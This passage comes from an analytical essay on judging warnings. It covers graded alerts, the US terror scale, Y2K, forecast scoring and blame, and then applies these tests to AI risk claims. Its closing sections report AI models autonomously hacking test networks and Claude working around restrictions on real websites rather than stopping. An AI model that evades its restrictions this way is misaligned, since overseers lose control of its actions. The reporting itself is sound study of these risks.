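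When observatories did raise the level beforehand, they stopped short of the top in 28 cases and reached a suitably high level in 10. Some forecasters may have chosen a middle level to avoid blame for either a miss or an expensive false alarm. But a middle level would also have been correct if the probability of an eruption was moderate. Most observatories did not publish probabilities, so we can't tell from the record which explanation is right.

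The number of alerts has also grown. Eruptions outnumbered alerts from 1996 to 2004, but from 2005 on there was on average at least one alert per eruption. Observatories may have become more willing to issue alerts, or better instruments may have revealed more unrest.

### Experiments with graded alarms

Graded alarms give people a reason to treat weak and strong evidence differently. In an experiment by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, 44 students supervised a simulated chemical plant while doing arithmetic. An alarm system checked 100 containers, of which 30 were faulty, and the students decided whether to repair each one without any other information. All three versions of the system had a d′ of 1.7 and raised 68 alerts, but they sorted the alerts differently:

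| System | Alerts | Share that were true | Average number of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | 68 red | 43% | 38 |
| Two grades | 16 red | 88% | 16 |
| | 52 yellow | 29% | 12 |
| Three grades | 16 red | 88% | 16 |
| | 18 amber | 50% | 12 |
| | 34 yellow | 18% | 1 |

Students with graded alerts made significantly fewer wrong decisions, and those with three grades made the fewest. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers that students failed to repair did not differ significantly between the systems. However, with about 15 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

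Students ignored about as many alerts as before, but with graded alerts they mostly ignored the yellow ones. This was sensible in the game because a needless repair and a missed fault were equally bad, so only alerts at least 50% likely to be true were worth acting on. If a missed fault had been ten times as bad as a needless repair, students should have acted on any alert more than 9% likely to be true, including yellow ones. Ignoring the yellow alerts would then have left about six faulty containers unrepaired. People can also ignore a low-grade warning before a disaster, when a probability of 18% is often reason enough to act.

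A later experiment suggests that some of the benefit comes from a better threshold, not from the extra grades. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) also tested a single alarm with a strict threshold. People using either this alarm or a three-grade one distinguished real faults from false ones better than people using an oversensitive single alarm. The strict-alarm group also missed the fewest faults, even though their alarm itself missed more, presumably because they trusted its alarms enough to act on them. The result applies to alarms that all call for the same response, such as a repair. It is less informative about volcano alerts, where a low level closes a trail and a high one evacuates a town.

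### The American colour-coded terrorism scale

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the American government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System. It had five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). According to the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen, its designers drew partly on DEFCON but did not copy its fixed actions for each level. They expected federal agencies and local officials to work out within a year what to do at each colour, and most never did. The official text in NOAA's *Security Advisory* lists only general measures that federal departments "should consider", along with any they devise themselves.

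Unless an alert level is tied to an agreed action, there is no cost of acting to weigh against the loss it would avert, so nobody can calculate the probability at which to raise the level. The US colour-coded terrorism scale also combined the likelihood of an attack with its severity, and critics said in 2002 that this would confuse people. In a 2003 poll, 73% of Americans knew the current colour, but only 9% said they had changed their routines because of the alerts.

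The national level never fell below yellow. By mid-2007 the government had raised it to orange eight times for all or part of the country, and to red once, for flights from Britain. The five-level scale therefore worked mostly as a two-level one. Yellow gives no information if it is in force every day, because it is then as common before an attack as at any other time.

Officials also had reasons to avoid the top of the scale. In February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, they lowered the level from orange to yellow so that raising it again when the war began would not take it to red. An official told the press that red would mean closing public facilities and could cause panic. In July 2005, after bombings in London, the government raised the level for public transport to orange while admitting that it had no specific information about an attack in the United States. It lowered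 the level a month later because there was no specific threat.

Local responses weakened. Police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but did much less during later ones. In August 2004, 40% of Americans thought that changes in the alert level were at least partly political. Research that Shapiro and Cohen cite found that the president's approval rating rose by an average of about three points after an increase in the level. This gave people a reason for suspicion, though it doesn't show that officials raised the level for political gain.

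An official task force reviewed the system in 2009 and found the public indifferent at best, with "a disturbing lack of public confidence", according to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009). The task force's members split evenly on whether to keep the colours. The minutes in the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) record that the system had worked reasonably well for police and other emergency services but poorly for the public.

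The task force thought the worst problem was that the level rose more easily than it fell. An official who lowers it just before an attack will face blame, but one who leaves it high pays nothing for the extra weeks of alert. "The escalators need to run both ways," the task force wrote, in a passage that Security Debrief reprints. It proposed these changes:

- cut the five levels to three and make "guarded" the normal one;
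- return to "guarded" automatically within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified a longer alert;
- limit each alert to the region or industry under threat;
- tell people what they can do, and explain afterwards what happened to the threat.

The old scale stayed in use while the government considered these ideas. In November 2010 the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* page still listed the country as yellow and air travel as orange. Those levels had not changed for nearly five years by the time the department scrapped the scale, according to The Washington Times (2011).

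The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, began on 26 April 2011 with two levels, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for a specific one expected very soon. The White House (2011) promised to tell the public about any threat that could affect them. Taylor (2011) explains in *USA transitions to National Terrorism Advisory System* that each alert names the threat and expires on a set date. These rules ended the permanent alert, but the new system then issued no alerts for years. Grossman (2015) called it "silent since its inception" and judged neither it nor its predecessor effective. Attacks in that period, including the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, came without an alert.

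The department's silence could have been correct if there was never credible evidence of a coming attack, but outsiders can't check whether there was. In December 2015 the department added a lower tier, the *bulletin*, for general threats that did not justify an alert. An expiry date makes officials reconsider a warning but doesn't make them end it, and the department replaced many expiring bulletins with new ones. As a result, the country again spent long periods under a general warning.

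### Rules for a graded system

Each level should have its own action, agreed in advance with the people who must carry it out. The American scale offers some evidence for this rule, because it worked better for emergency services, which had written plans for each colour, than for the public, which had none. Emergency services also received more information and had staff whose job was to respond, so the plans may not explain all of the difference. The rule also applies to the capability levels that AI companies use to decide on safeguards for their models.

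An alert scale should have one level for each distinct action, so officials should merge levels that lead people to do the same thing. The experiments found some benefit from two or three levels, but none tested a scale as long as the American one.

An alert should end on a set date unless officials publish a reason to extend it. A week suits Japan's advisories because the added risk of another large earthquake fades quickly after the first. Volcanic unrest can last for months, so observatories need to be able to renew an alert. Nobody has run an experiment to test whether expiry dates preserve trust, but the American record shows what can happen without them.

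Officials should state likelihood and severity separately, as the Met Office's grid does. Where possible, they should also give the probability itself, which was better at getting people to act than a recommendation alone in Bolton and Katok's experiment.

Finally, agencies should record how often the event follows each level. With the thresholds in the worked example, an attack should follow between 7.5% and 50% of the alerts that stop at a partial call-up, and between 1.7% and 7.5% of those that stop at reinforcing the front. If attacks follow 60% of the alerts that stop at a partial call-up over a long record, officials are ordering partial call-ups when they should order full ones. If attacks follow only 3%, they are calling up reservists when reinforcing the front would be enough.

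## Judging a warning that has not come true

An agency that records how often the event follows each alert must decide what to write beside the alerts that no event followed, which will usually be most of them. Counting them all as mistakes would be unfair, because an unfulfilled warning can be any of these:

| Kind | What happened | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The evidence had a harmless cause, or the warner misread it | The American missile alarm of June 1980, which came from a faulty chip | A check of the original evidence |
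| Near miss | The event came but narrowly missed the people warned | Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, for South Carolina | Records of the event |
| Postponed | An enemy planned an attack and then delayed it | Perhaps the attack that Israel expected in May 1973 | The enemy's records, often decades later |
| Averted | People heeded the warning and prevented the harm | Perhaps the year-2000 computer problem | What happened where nobody took precautions |
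| Not yet due | The period that the warning covers has not ended | A 30-year earthquake forecast after ten quiet years | A date on the warning |

In a 2007 study of weather warnings, Barnes and colleagues called near misses "close calls" and argued that sorting warnings only into hits and false alarms is too crude. If a tornado touches down just outside the warned area, the warning officially counts as a false alarm, but residents who saw the funnel cloud may trust the next warning more. The UCL Warning Research Centre, however, uses "near miss" for a dangerous event that came without a warning and happened to do no harm.

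Every kind of unfulfilled warning except "wrong" gives the warner an excuse, so a warner who claims one of them should have evidence beyond the fact that nothing happened. Critics also need more than a quiet outcome, which is weak evidence against a moderate probability, as at La Soufrière. To show that the warning was wrong, they have to find fault with the evidence or the probability behind it.

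### The year-2000 computer problem

Averted disasters are the hardest cases to identify, and the year-2000 problem (Y2K) is a famous disputed example. Early programmers saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s, consultants and governments warned that computers everywhere could fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on preparations and Australia about A$12 billion, and no serious disruption followed.

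The software engineer Martyn Thomas, who led the accounting firm Deloitte's international consulting on the Y2K problem, believes that the work prevented real harm. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes what companies found in tests. In 1997 Chrysler turned an assembly plant's clocks forward to the last day of 1999, and the security system shut down and let nobody in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found 83 that used dates, of which three (about 4%) would have gone wrong. Any one of the three would have forced Kraft to stop a production line, because it could not sell food that might be undercooked.

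Some Y2K faults got past the repairs. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists late Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies, an outage at Hong Kong's futures exchange and trouble with a spy satellite system. The committee, which had spent almost two years urging people to prepare, judged the spending necessary.

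In 1999 the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that most organisations should fix Y2K faults as they appeared. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that the best evidence for judging the warnings is what happened where people did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its repairs covered only critical systems. Many small firms and schools in English-speaking countries did nothing. All of them had few problems, if any. This is a fair test because some of the people who gave warnings had publicly predicted trouble in such places. A British taskforce, for example, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year.

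The Senate committee admitted that the lack of Y2K disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising". It suggested that outsiders had known little about other countries' computers, that late starters had borrowed tools and experience from the leaders, that multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare, and that many organisations had extra staff ready to switch to manual operation. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that the committee's chairman also said many people abroad had been too embarrassed to report their problems. People could have hidden a faulty payroll out of embarrassment, but not a national power failure. The point about borrowed tools is stronger, but Quiggin replies that if late starters could prepare so cheaply, Australia should have done the same.

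He also thinks the quiet of 1999 should have settled the matter in advance. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come that year, as companies began to process dates in 2000, yet nobody reported a failure in a critical system. This is good evidence against the worst predictions but weak evidence against milder ones. Someone who expected ten critical failures in all should have expected 3.5 of them in 1999, and the chance of seeing none was only about 3%. For someone who expected two in all, that chance was about 50%. The quiet also gave little evidence about *embedded chips*, the small processors inside lifts and factory equipment, because Gartner expected those to fail mainly at midnight on 31 December.

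The best evidence on embedded chips came from tests. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2% to 3% of the chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

Y2K was therefore several warnings, some more accurate than others. The warning about embedded chips was mostly wrong, and the one about small businesses was much exaggerated. The warning about old software in large organisations was probably right, and repairs probably averted some of the harm, though the likely harm was costly confusion rather than social collapse. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years later, Quiggin reports that hardly anyone has changed sides and that almost no serious research was done on what the spending achieved. One of his readers, who had worked on laboratory software, replied that his team found faults that could have delayed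 urgent medical tests. A survey comparing similar firms that had and had not made repairs could have shown how common such faults were, and it would have cost very little compared with the billions spent.

### How much a quiet period should count

Most warnings can't be tested against a country that ignored them, and the only evidence is that time has passed and nothing has happened. Suppose that a warner puts the chance of a disaster at 5% a year, a sceptic puts it at 0.5%, and an observer thinks at first that either is equally likely to be right. If the warner is right, the chance of ten quiet years is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If the sceptic is right, it is 0.995¹⁰, or 95%. The odds between them move from even to 60 against 95, or about 39 to 61. Longer quiet periods have these effects:

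| Quiet years | Odds, warner to sceptic | Observer's estimate for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 to 50 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 39 to 61 | 2.2% |
| 30 | 20 to 80 | 1.4% |
| 50 | 9 to 91 | 0.9% |

The last column averages the two estimates, weighting each by how likely it now looks to be right. If a precaution costs 1% of the loss it would avert, it stays worth taking for about 45 quiet years. Most people would have stopped listening to the warner long before then. A single disaster would multiply the odds in the warner's favour by ten, so one just after the first ten quiet years would raise them to about 86 to 14.

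A bolder warning loses credibility much faster. If the warner had put the chance of disaster within ten years at 90%, that would have implied only a 10% chance of a quiet decade. After ten quiet years, the odds that the warner was right would be about 10 to 90. The same quiet decade should barely reduce confidence in the more cautious warner, so a critic has to know how likely each warner said the disaster was.

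Precautions further weaken the evidence from quiet years. If people heeded the warning and their precautions would have stopped half of all disasters, ten quiet years would move the odds only to about 44 to 56. A warner who wants to argue that precautions prevented a disaster should say beforehand what they will prevent and what should still happen without them. Otherwise, as Quiggin observed of Y2K, people can always credit the remedy for the quiet.

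### Scoring many forecasts

A forecaster's accuracy is hard to judge from one outcome but can be much easier to judge from a long record. If warnings at 5% are accurate, about one in twenty should come true. The usual measure of a record is the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

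If a forecaster issues 100 warnings at 5% and five come true, the Brier score is 0.0475, where lower is better. Someone who had said 50% every time would score 0.25, so the Brier score clearly penalizes gross exaggeration. But someone who had called all 100 dangers impossible would score 0.05, almost as good as the accurate forecaster. A logarithmic score works better for rare disasters because its penalty for calling something impossible that then happens is unlimited.

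No method can score a warning that gives no date, because a claim like "There will be a wolf attack one day" never turns out false. In the discussion under *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader points out that a warner who wants to keep people's trust would do best to give no timetable. Another answers that people learn to ignore such warners. People may learn to ignore a stranger, but they are less likely to ignore a famous expert or a government agency.

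Vague wording has the same effect. *National Intelligence Estimates*, the US intelligence agencies' joint assessments for policymakers, used to include a page defining a scale of words from "remote" to "almost certainly". McClelland searched several years of unclassified estimates and found that the predictions themselves seldom used these words. They much more often said that something "could" happen, which is true of almost anything. He argues that proper records would probably show that intelligence analysts do better from day to day than policymakers think.

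### The boy who cried 5%

In a post on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Katja Grace argues that a good warner will often look wrong. She uses the same reasoning as Nesse's smoke detector principle. If a wolf attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one attack, so most of a good warner's warnings should be false alarms. Yet people treat a single unfulfilled warning as an embarrassment. Grace noticed this when people asked her whether AI safety researchers had cried wolf about an earlier language model. Her instinct was to assure them that nobody had, but she came to think this answer accepted the premise that even one such warning would be shameful. People who believe this premise will hold back their one warning until everyone can already see the danger.

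In Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (2022), which appears under the name Kat Spartz, a boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come, find nothing and call him an alarmist. When he shouts the same thing the next day, only some of them come. On the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats them all.

The villagers gave up on the boy who cried wolf much too soon. If a warning of a 5% chance of a wolf is accurate, no wolf comes 95% of the time, and two such warnings in a row pass without a wolf 90% of the time. Suppose that a villager thought at first that the boy was equally likely to be accurate or to be shouting at random, in which case the real chance of a wolf was only 0.1%. Two days without a wolf should have reduced the villager's confidence in the boy from 50% to about 47%. On the third day, the villager should still have put the chance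 of a wolf at 2.4%, which is high enough to act on when the wolf would eat everyone.

The parable makes the villagers' choice look easier than it often is. The philosopher Michael Plant commented that if the boy shouts "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance is at least 5%, without giving the number, people will understandably ignore him, as they do oversensitive car alarms. A reader of Grace's post pointed out that the shepherd may lose 100 times as much from a wolf as from a false alarm, while his neighbours lose only ten times as much. In that case, the shepherd should shout when the chance of a wolf is 5%, but his neighbours are right to ignore him.

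The more serious reply is that the same reasoning could excuse any alarmist. Someone who has predicted disaster every year for decades can always say that the chance was low but worth mentioning. Grace concedes this, and her answer is to collect each warner's predictions and score them. The excuse then runs out at a predictable speed. If a warner's 5% forecasts are accurate and independent of one another, the chance that none has come true is:

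| Number of 5% warnings | Chance that none has come true |
|---|---|
| 3 | 86% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

After about 60 such warnings with no event, the warner's probabilities are very likely too high. An alarmist can avoid this test by never stating a probability, but listeners can reasonably give less weight to warners who refuse to state one.

The record must also show discrimination. Someone who warns every day can't show it, because there are no days without a warning to compare.

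Neither test works well for a disaster that could happen only once, because nobody will ever have 60 outcomes to count. Observers can instead score the smaller predictions that follow from the warner's reasoning. At La Soufrière, they could check the ash for fresh glass long before anyone knew whether the volcano would erupt. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public risk assessment, advises people facing new risks to listen to experts and to be suspicious of their own urge to dismiss an unwelcome messenger. This is a sensible starting point, but Tazieff and Brousse were both experts, so it can't replace checking their predictions.

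### How blame moves the threshold

Warners who want to avoid blame may use a threshold far from the one that suits the public. If an adviser expects a miss to bring four times as much blame as a false alarm, the adviser minimizes expected blame by warning only when the danger is more than 20% likely. At 20%, a four-in-five chance of the smaller blame balances a one-in-five chance of the larger. If the public's cost–loss ratio is 1%, the adviser will keep quiet about dangers between 1% and 20% likely, which people would want to hear about.

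McClelland suggests that a well-publicised error pushes people towards the opposite error. His main example is the false report of Iraqi weapons that followed the failure to anticipate the September 11 attacks. He also gives a naval example. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the USS *Stark*, which had its alarm switched off. The crew had tracked the plane but did not consider it hostile. In July 1988 another American warship in the Gulf, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

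McClelland says only that it is "not unreasonable to speculate" about such a link. The link is plausible, because people in laboratory experiments do move their thresholds when the costs of the two errors change. But the cases are weak evidence for it. If misses and false alarms were equally common and came in random order, the next error after a miss would still be a false alarm half the time. Each case also has other possible causes. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. American analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991, so they had reason to fear another miss in Iraq even without the attack on New York.

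Moving the threshold after a miss can also be justified. Captains learned from the attack on the *Stark* that a plane that looked harmless might fire on them, and by the cost–loss rule a higher base rate justifies acting on weaker evidence. It is an overcorrection if the threshold moves further than the new information warrants. McClelland also thinks that different groups of analysts learned opposite lessons. Those who watched for terrorists learned that a miss was the worse mistake, and learned it again after a man tried to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009. Those who assessed weapons programmes learned from Iraq to avoid exaggeration. If so, policymakers who read reports from both groups should not assume that they mean the same thing by "likely".

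The best evidence that fear of blame keeps people quiet comes from ten studies by Caviola and colleagues. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never appeared. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who would have to use their own names rated their willingness to warn at 4.56, and those who could stay anonymous rated it at 5.25.

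In another study, participants imagined warning either of a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people or of one with a 99% chance of killing a million, which have nearly equal expected deaths. They were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when the storm was unlikely (3.67 against 3.24).

The researchers then asked 498 elected local officials in the United States to imagine writing a newspaper article about a threat to their town's revenue. Some read of a 1% chance of losing $100 million and others of a 99% chance of losing $1 million. The officials rated whether they would rather sign the article or publish it anonymously on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.87 for the unlikely loss and 4.14 for the likely one. They preferred anonymity more for the unlikely loss, so 1 must stand for anonymity and 5 for signing. Both averages are well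 towards signing, so most officials apparently would sign either warning, with only slightly more hesitation about the unlikely loss.

These differences are consistent but mostly modest, and the participants were only imagining the blame, with no jobs at risk. They were probably right to expect blame, though. In a further study, even judges and lawyers rated a decision to warn as less justified when the danger had not occurred, although the warner had the same information in both cases.

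Fear of blame can also encourage precautions. Before 2000, a manager who proposed fixing computer faults as they appeared would have gained little if the plan worked and risked a lawsuit if it failed. One who ordered a complete overhaul risked almost nothing, since a quiet New Year would look like success. Quiggin thinks these incentives, strongest in countries where people sue readily, explain much of the spending on Year 2000 repairs.

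The remedy must therefore depend on whether people are afraid to warn or afraid to express doubt. Caviola and colleagues recommend systems that let experts warn anonymously if they are afraid to do so openly. Where nobody dares to doubt, Quiggin wants an official sceptic, like the "devil's advocate" whom the Catholic Church once appointed to argue against each proposed saint. The public can't check the record of an anonymous warner, but an agency could solve this by keeping the names secret and publishing each warner's scores under a number.

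Careful phrasing may also protect the warner, but the evidence is mixed. Caviola and colleagues found that people blamed a warner less if the warner had called the risk unlikely but still worth addressing. Collins and Hahn (2019), in *We might be wrong*, conclude from surveys that hedging does not protect a speaker's reputation. The two findings may be compatible, because "this might happen" only softens a claim, while "this is unlikely, but worth preparing for" also gives the reason for acting. Nobody seems to have compared the two phrasings directly.

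### After a false alarm

The agency should first work out which kind of unfulfilled warning it issued, then tell people what it found and what it still doesn't know. According to the UCL Warning Research Centre, people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond as readily to the next warning, and explanations make them more willing to accept repeated ones. The centre's briefing gives no figures for this. It also compares a sound warning to fire insurance, which isn't wasted if the house doesn't burn down.

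Experiments offer some indirect support for the idea that explaining a false alarm preserves trust. *Brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance* (2021) reports that drawing attention to changes in official pandemic advice did harm, and that briefly telling people beforehand to expect changes overcame that harm. However, this explanation came in advance and concerned revised advice, not false alarms. In Bolton and Katok's experiment, explaining how the forecasters had arrived at their advice reduced the cry-wolf effect only a little. It is reasonable to expect an honest explanation to preserve some trust after a single false alarm, but less so after the eighth false siren from the same dam.

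People who acted on the warning may feel foolish, so if they did the right thing, the agency should tell them so plainly. Its explanation should include the probability and costs it recorded beforehand, as Marzocchi and Woo advise, because a figure that first appears after a false alarm looks like an excuse. The agency can address any remaining doubts in its next warning. As Hurricane Sandy, which killed 285 people in seven countries, approached the American coast in October 2012, the National Weather Service asked residents who thought the storm was over-hyped to "err on the side of caution".

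The agency's changes should depend on why the warning did not come true. If a sensor failed or someone misread the data, it should repair the fault and leave the threshold alone. If the evidence was sound but the danger did not materialise, it should usually change nothing and add the case to its record. It should lower its stated probabilities only when a long record shows that events follow its warnings less often than those probabilities imply, and it should move the threshold only if its estimate of the costs, or of how people respond, has changed.

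## Applying the tests to warnings about AI

Warnings about AI differ in how easily they can be tested. A laboratory can check within weeks whether a program can break into computer networks. A warning that AI could kill everyone has no past case to learn from, and if it came true, nobody would be left to record it as a hit. Critics often list both kinds together as false alarms.

### The charge and the reply

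In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) writes that technology executives announced unimaginable risks "five years ago, three years ago, last month, yesterday", and that none of it has come to pass. He calls this *criti-hype*, which means advertising a product by warning how powerful it is. He accepts that AI could help to build biological weapons or attack infrastructure, but argues that constant exaggeration leaves people unable to tell when a warning is serious.

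Marcus wants much more work on AI safety, but he makes a similar complaint in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks that the predictions of AI "doomers" have been wrong "nearly without exception". Marcus fears that nobody will listen when a truly dangerous system arrives. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) treats AI as the latest in a series of popular predictions of doom, after nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming.

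Defenders of the warnings reply that critics seldom cite a specific prediction that failed. One AI safety advocate asked on Twitter for any dated forecast of an AI catastrophe that had already proved false, and received none. This is weak evidence, since most people who saw the request probably shared the advocate's views. But much of what critics cite is proposed regulation rather than predictions, and under the cost–loss rule a precaution can be right even when the disaster is unlikely.

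A proposal can still show that someone's threshold for warning is too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy non-profit, recommended strict requirements for models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, arguing that such models might threaten humanity's existence. Meta had already released a model above that line for anyone to download. The same advocate considers the recommendation a mistake that feeds the charge of crying wolf.

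Many critics also doubt the warners' motives. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* calls AI executives' warnings "as much a sales tactic" as a sincere prediction. Alexander (2026) answers in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, at 10% or more.

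Alexander is not neutral, because he helped write the forecast *AI 2027*. The survey is still good evidence that companies did not invent the fear. It is much weaker evidence that 10% is the right figure, because knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to forecast its effects. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects that journalists assumed that the people making the technology must know best.

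### What the warnings claimed

The best-known warnings, with any date or probability that came with them, are:

| Warning | Kind | Date or probability given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds its full text generator GPT-2 (February 2019) | Capability | None | Exaggerated for GPT-2 |
| Open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models (March 2023) | Catastrophe, among other harms | None | Impossible to score |
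| Statement comparing the "risk of extinction" with pandemics and nuclear war (May 2023) | Catastrophe | None | Impossible to score |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills almost everyone (April 2025) | Catastrophe | Mid-2030 | Not yet due, but one detail was wrong |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability (April 2026) | Capability | Already present | Largely true |
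| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic on human extinction (September 2026) | Catastrophe | Over 10% within ten years | Not due until 2036 |
| Various warnings that AI systems would deceive people or evade limits | Incident | Usually none | True on a small scale |

OpenAI said in 2019 that it was worried about "malicious applications" of GPT-2, such as fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could then use GPT-2, and no great harm followed, so the warning was too strong for that model. But the precaution only delayed one research model by about nine months, so it was reasonable even if harm was quite unlikely. Misinformation and deepfakes did become real problems with later systems, as Marcus acknowledges.

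The two statements of 2023 are harder to judge. The Christian Science Monitor's *Test for humans* reports that hundreds of AI researchers and others signed the one about extinction. That statement says only how high a priority the risk should have, which no event could prove wrong. The pause letter did not predict a disaster within six months, so the uneventful six months that followed do not prove it wrong. The signatories of both statements avoided the risk of a failed forecast, but they gave the public no way to check their judgment.

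*AI 2027* describes a race between AI companies in detail and has two endings. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) recounts one, in which a superintelligent AI kills people with biological weapons in mid-2030 and hunts the survivors with drones. In the other, the leading company discovers that its model has dangerous aims and shuts it down. *AI 2027* shows how a disaster could happen but gives no probability for the first ending.

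One part of the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a single company dominates the American race, has already proved wrong. At the start of 2026, AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, admitted in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) that several companies were competing for the lead. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had made a similar point in August 2025. He declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong" because competing models were so close in ability, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

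Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints a post by Sacks, which argues that rivals could not keep overtaking one another if one model were rapidly improving itself. The continued overtaking is good evidence that no such take-off had begun by August 2025. *AI 2027* did not expect one until 2027, so the argument could not refute that forecast. Sacks added that the race could change.

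The same tests apply to sceptics' predictions. In the summer of 2025, Marcus wrote that he was hard-pressed to find any domain in which language models acted without human help, but they now do so in hacking. He also thought it unbelievable that the models' main weaknesses would all disappear within two to three years, a forecast that is not due until 2027 or 2028. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away". He gives no date or probability, so his claim, like the statements of 2023, cannot be scored.

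### Hacking ability

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. This programme, Project Glasswing, cost more than $100 million.

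Within a day of the Mythos announcement, somebody had reposted a 2019 article on a forum under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. A critic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not test the model. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an alarmed video about the model, later wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities.

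Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to turn a software flaw into a working attack, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was also much better at finding flaws, because organisations in Project Glasswing reported many more flaws but were also spending far more on looking for them.

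Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks and was launched without causing a catastrophe. This comparison is useful, like the one with countries that did little about the year-2000 problem, and it suggests that the restriction may have averted less harm than Anthropic's supporters think. But GPT-5.5 was well behind at building attacks, the ability that had improved sharply. And Anthropic had warned about what its model could do, so the lack of a catastrophe doesn't show that the warning was false.

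The British government's AI Security Institute has since provided stronger evidence. In April, it described the model as "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

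The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had broken into this network in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. If its true success rate on this network were below 78%, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs would be less than one in twenty.

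In the test, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result still shows that the warnings about AI hacking were not a false alarm, but because of these conditions it doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a well-guarded company. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's cyber-security agency has told organisations to reassess their resilience.

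AI hacking ability grew fairly steadily, so the value of the April warning is open to question. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that Mythos was roughly on trend, given its larger size and the elapsed time, but that it crossed a line beyond which hacking ability was frightening. Fox (2026), in *5 Takes on Mythos*, also describes a threshold effect. On Epoch AI's figures, other models would have reached the same level by about November, so the warning gave defenders several months to repair software before such tools became common.

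### Incidents

People who worry about AI have long warned that systems would deceive their users or get around their restrictions. Systems now do both, usually with little harm. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

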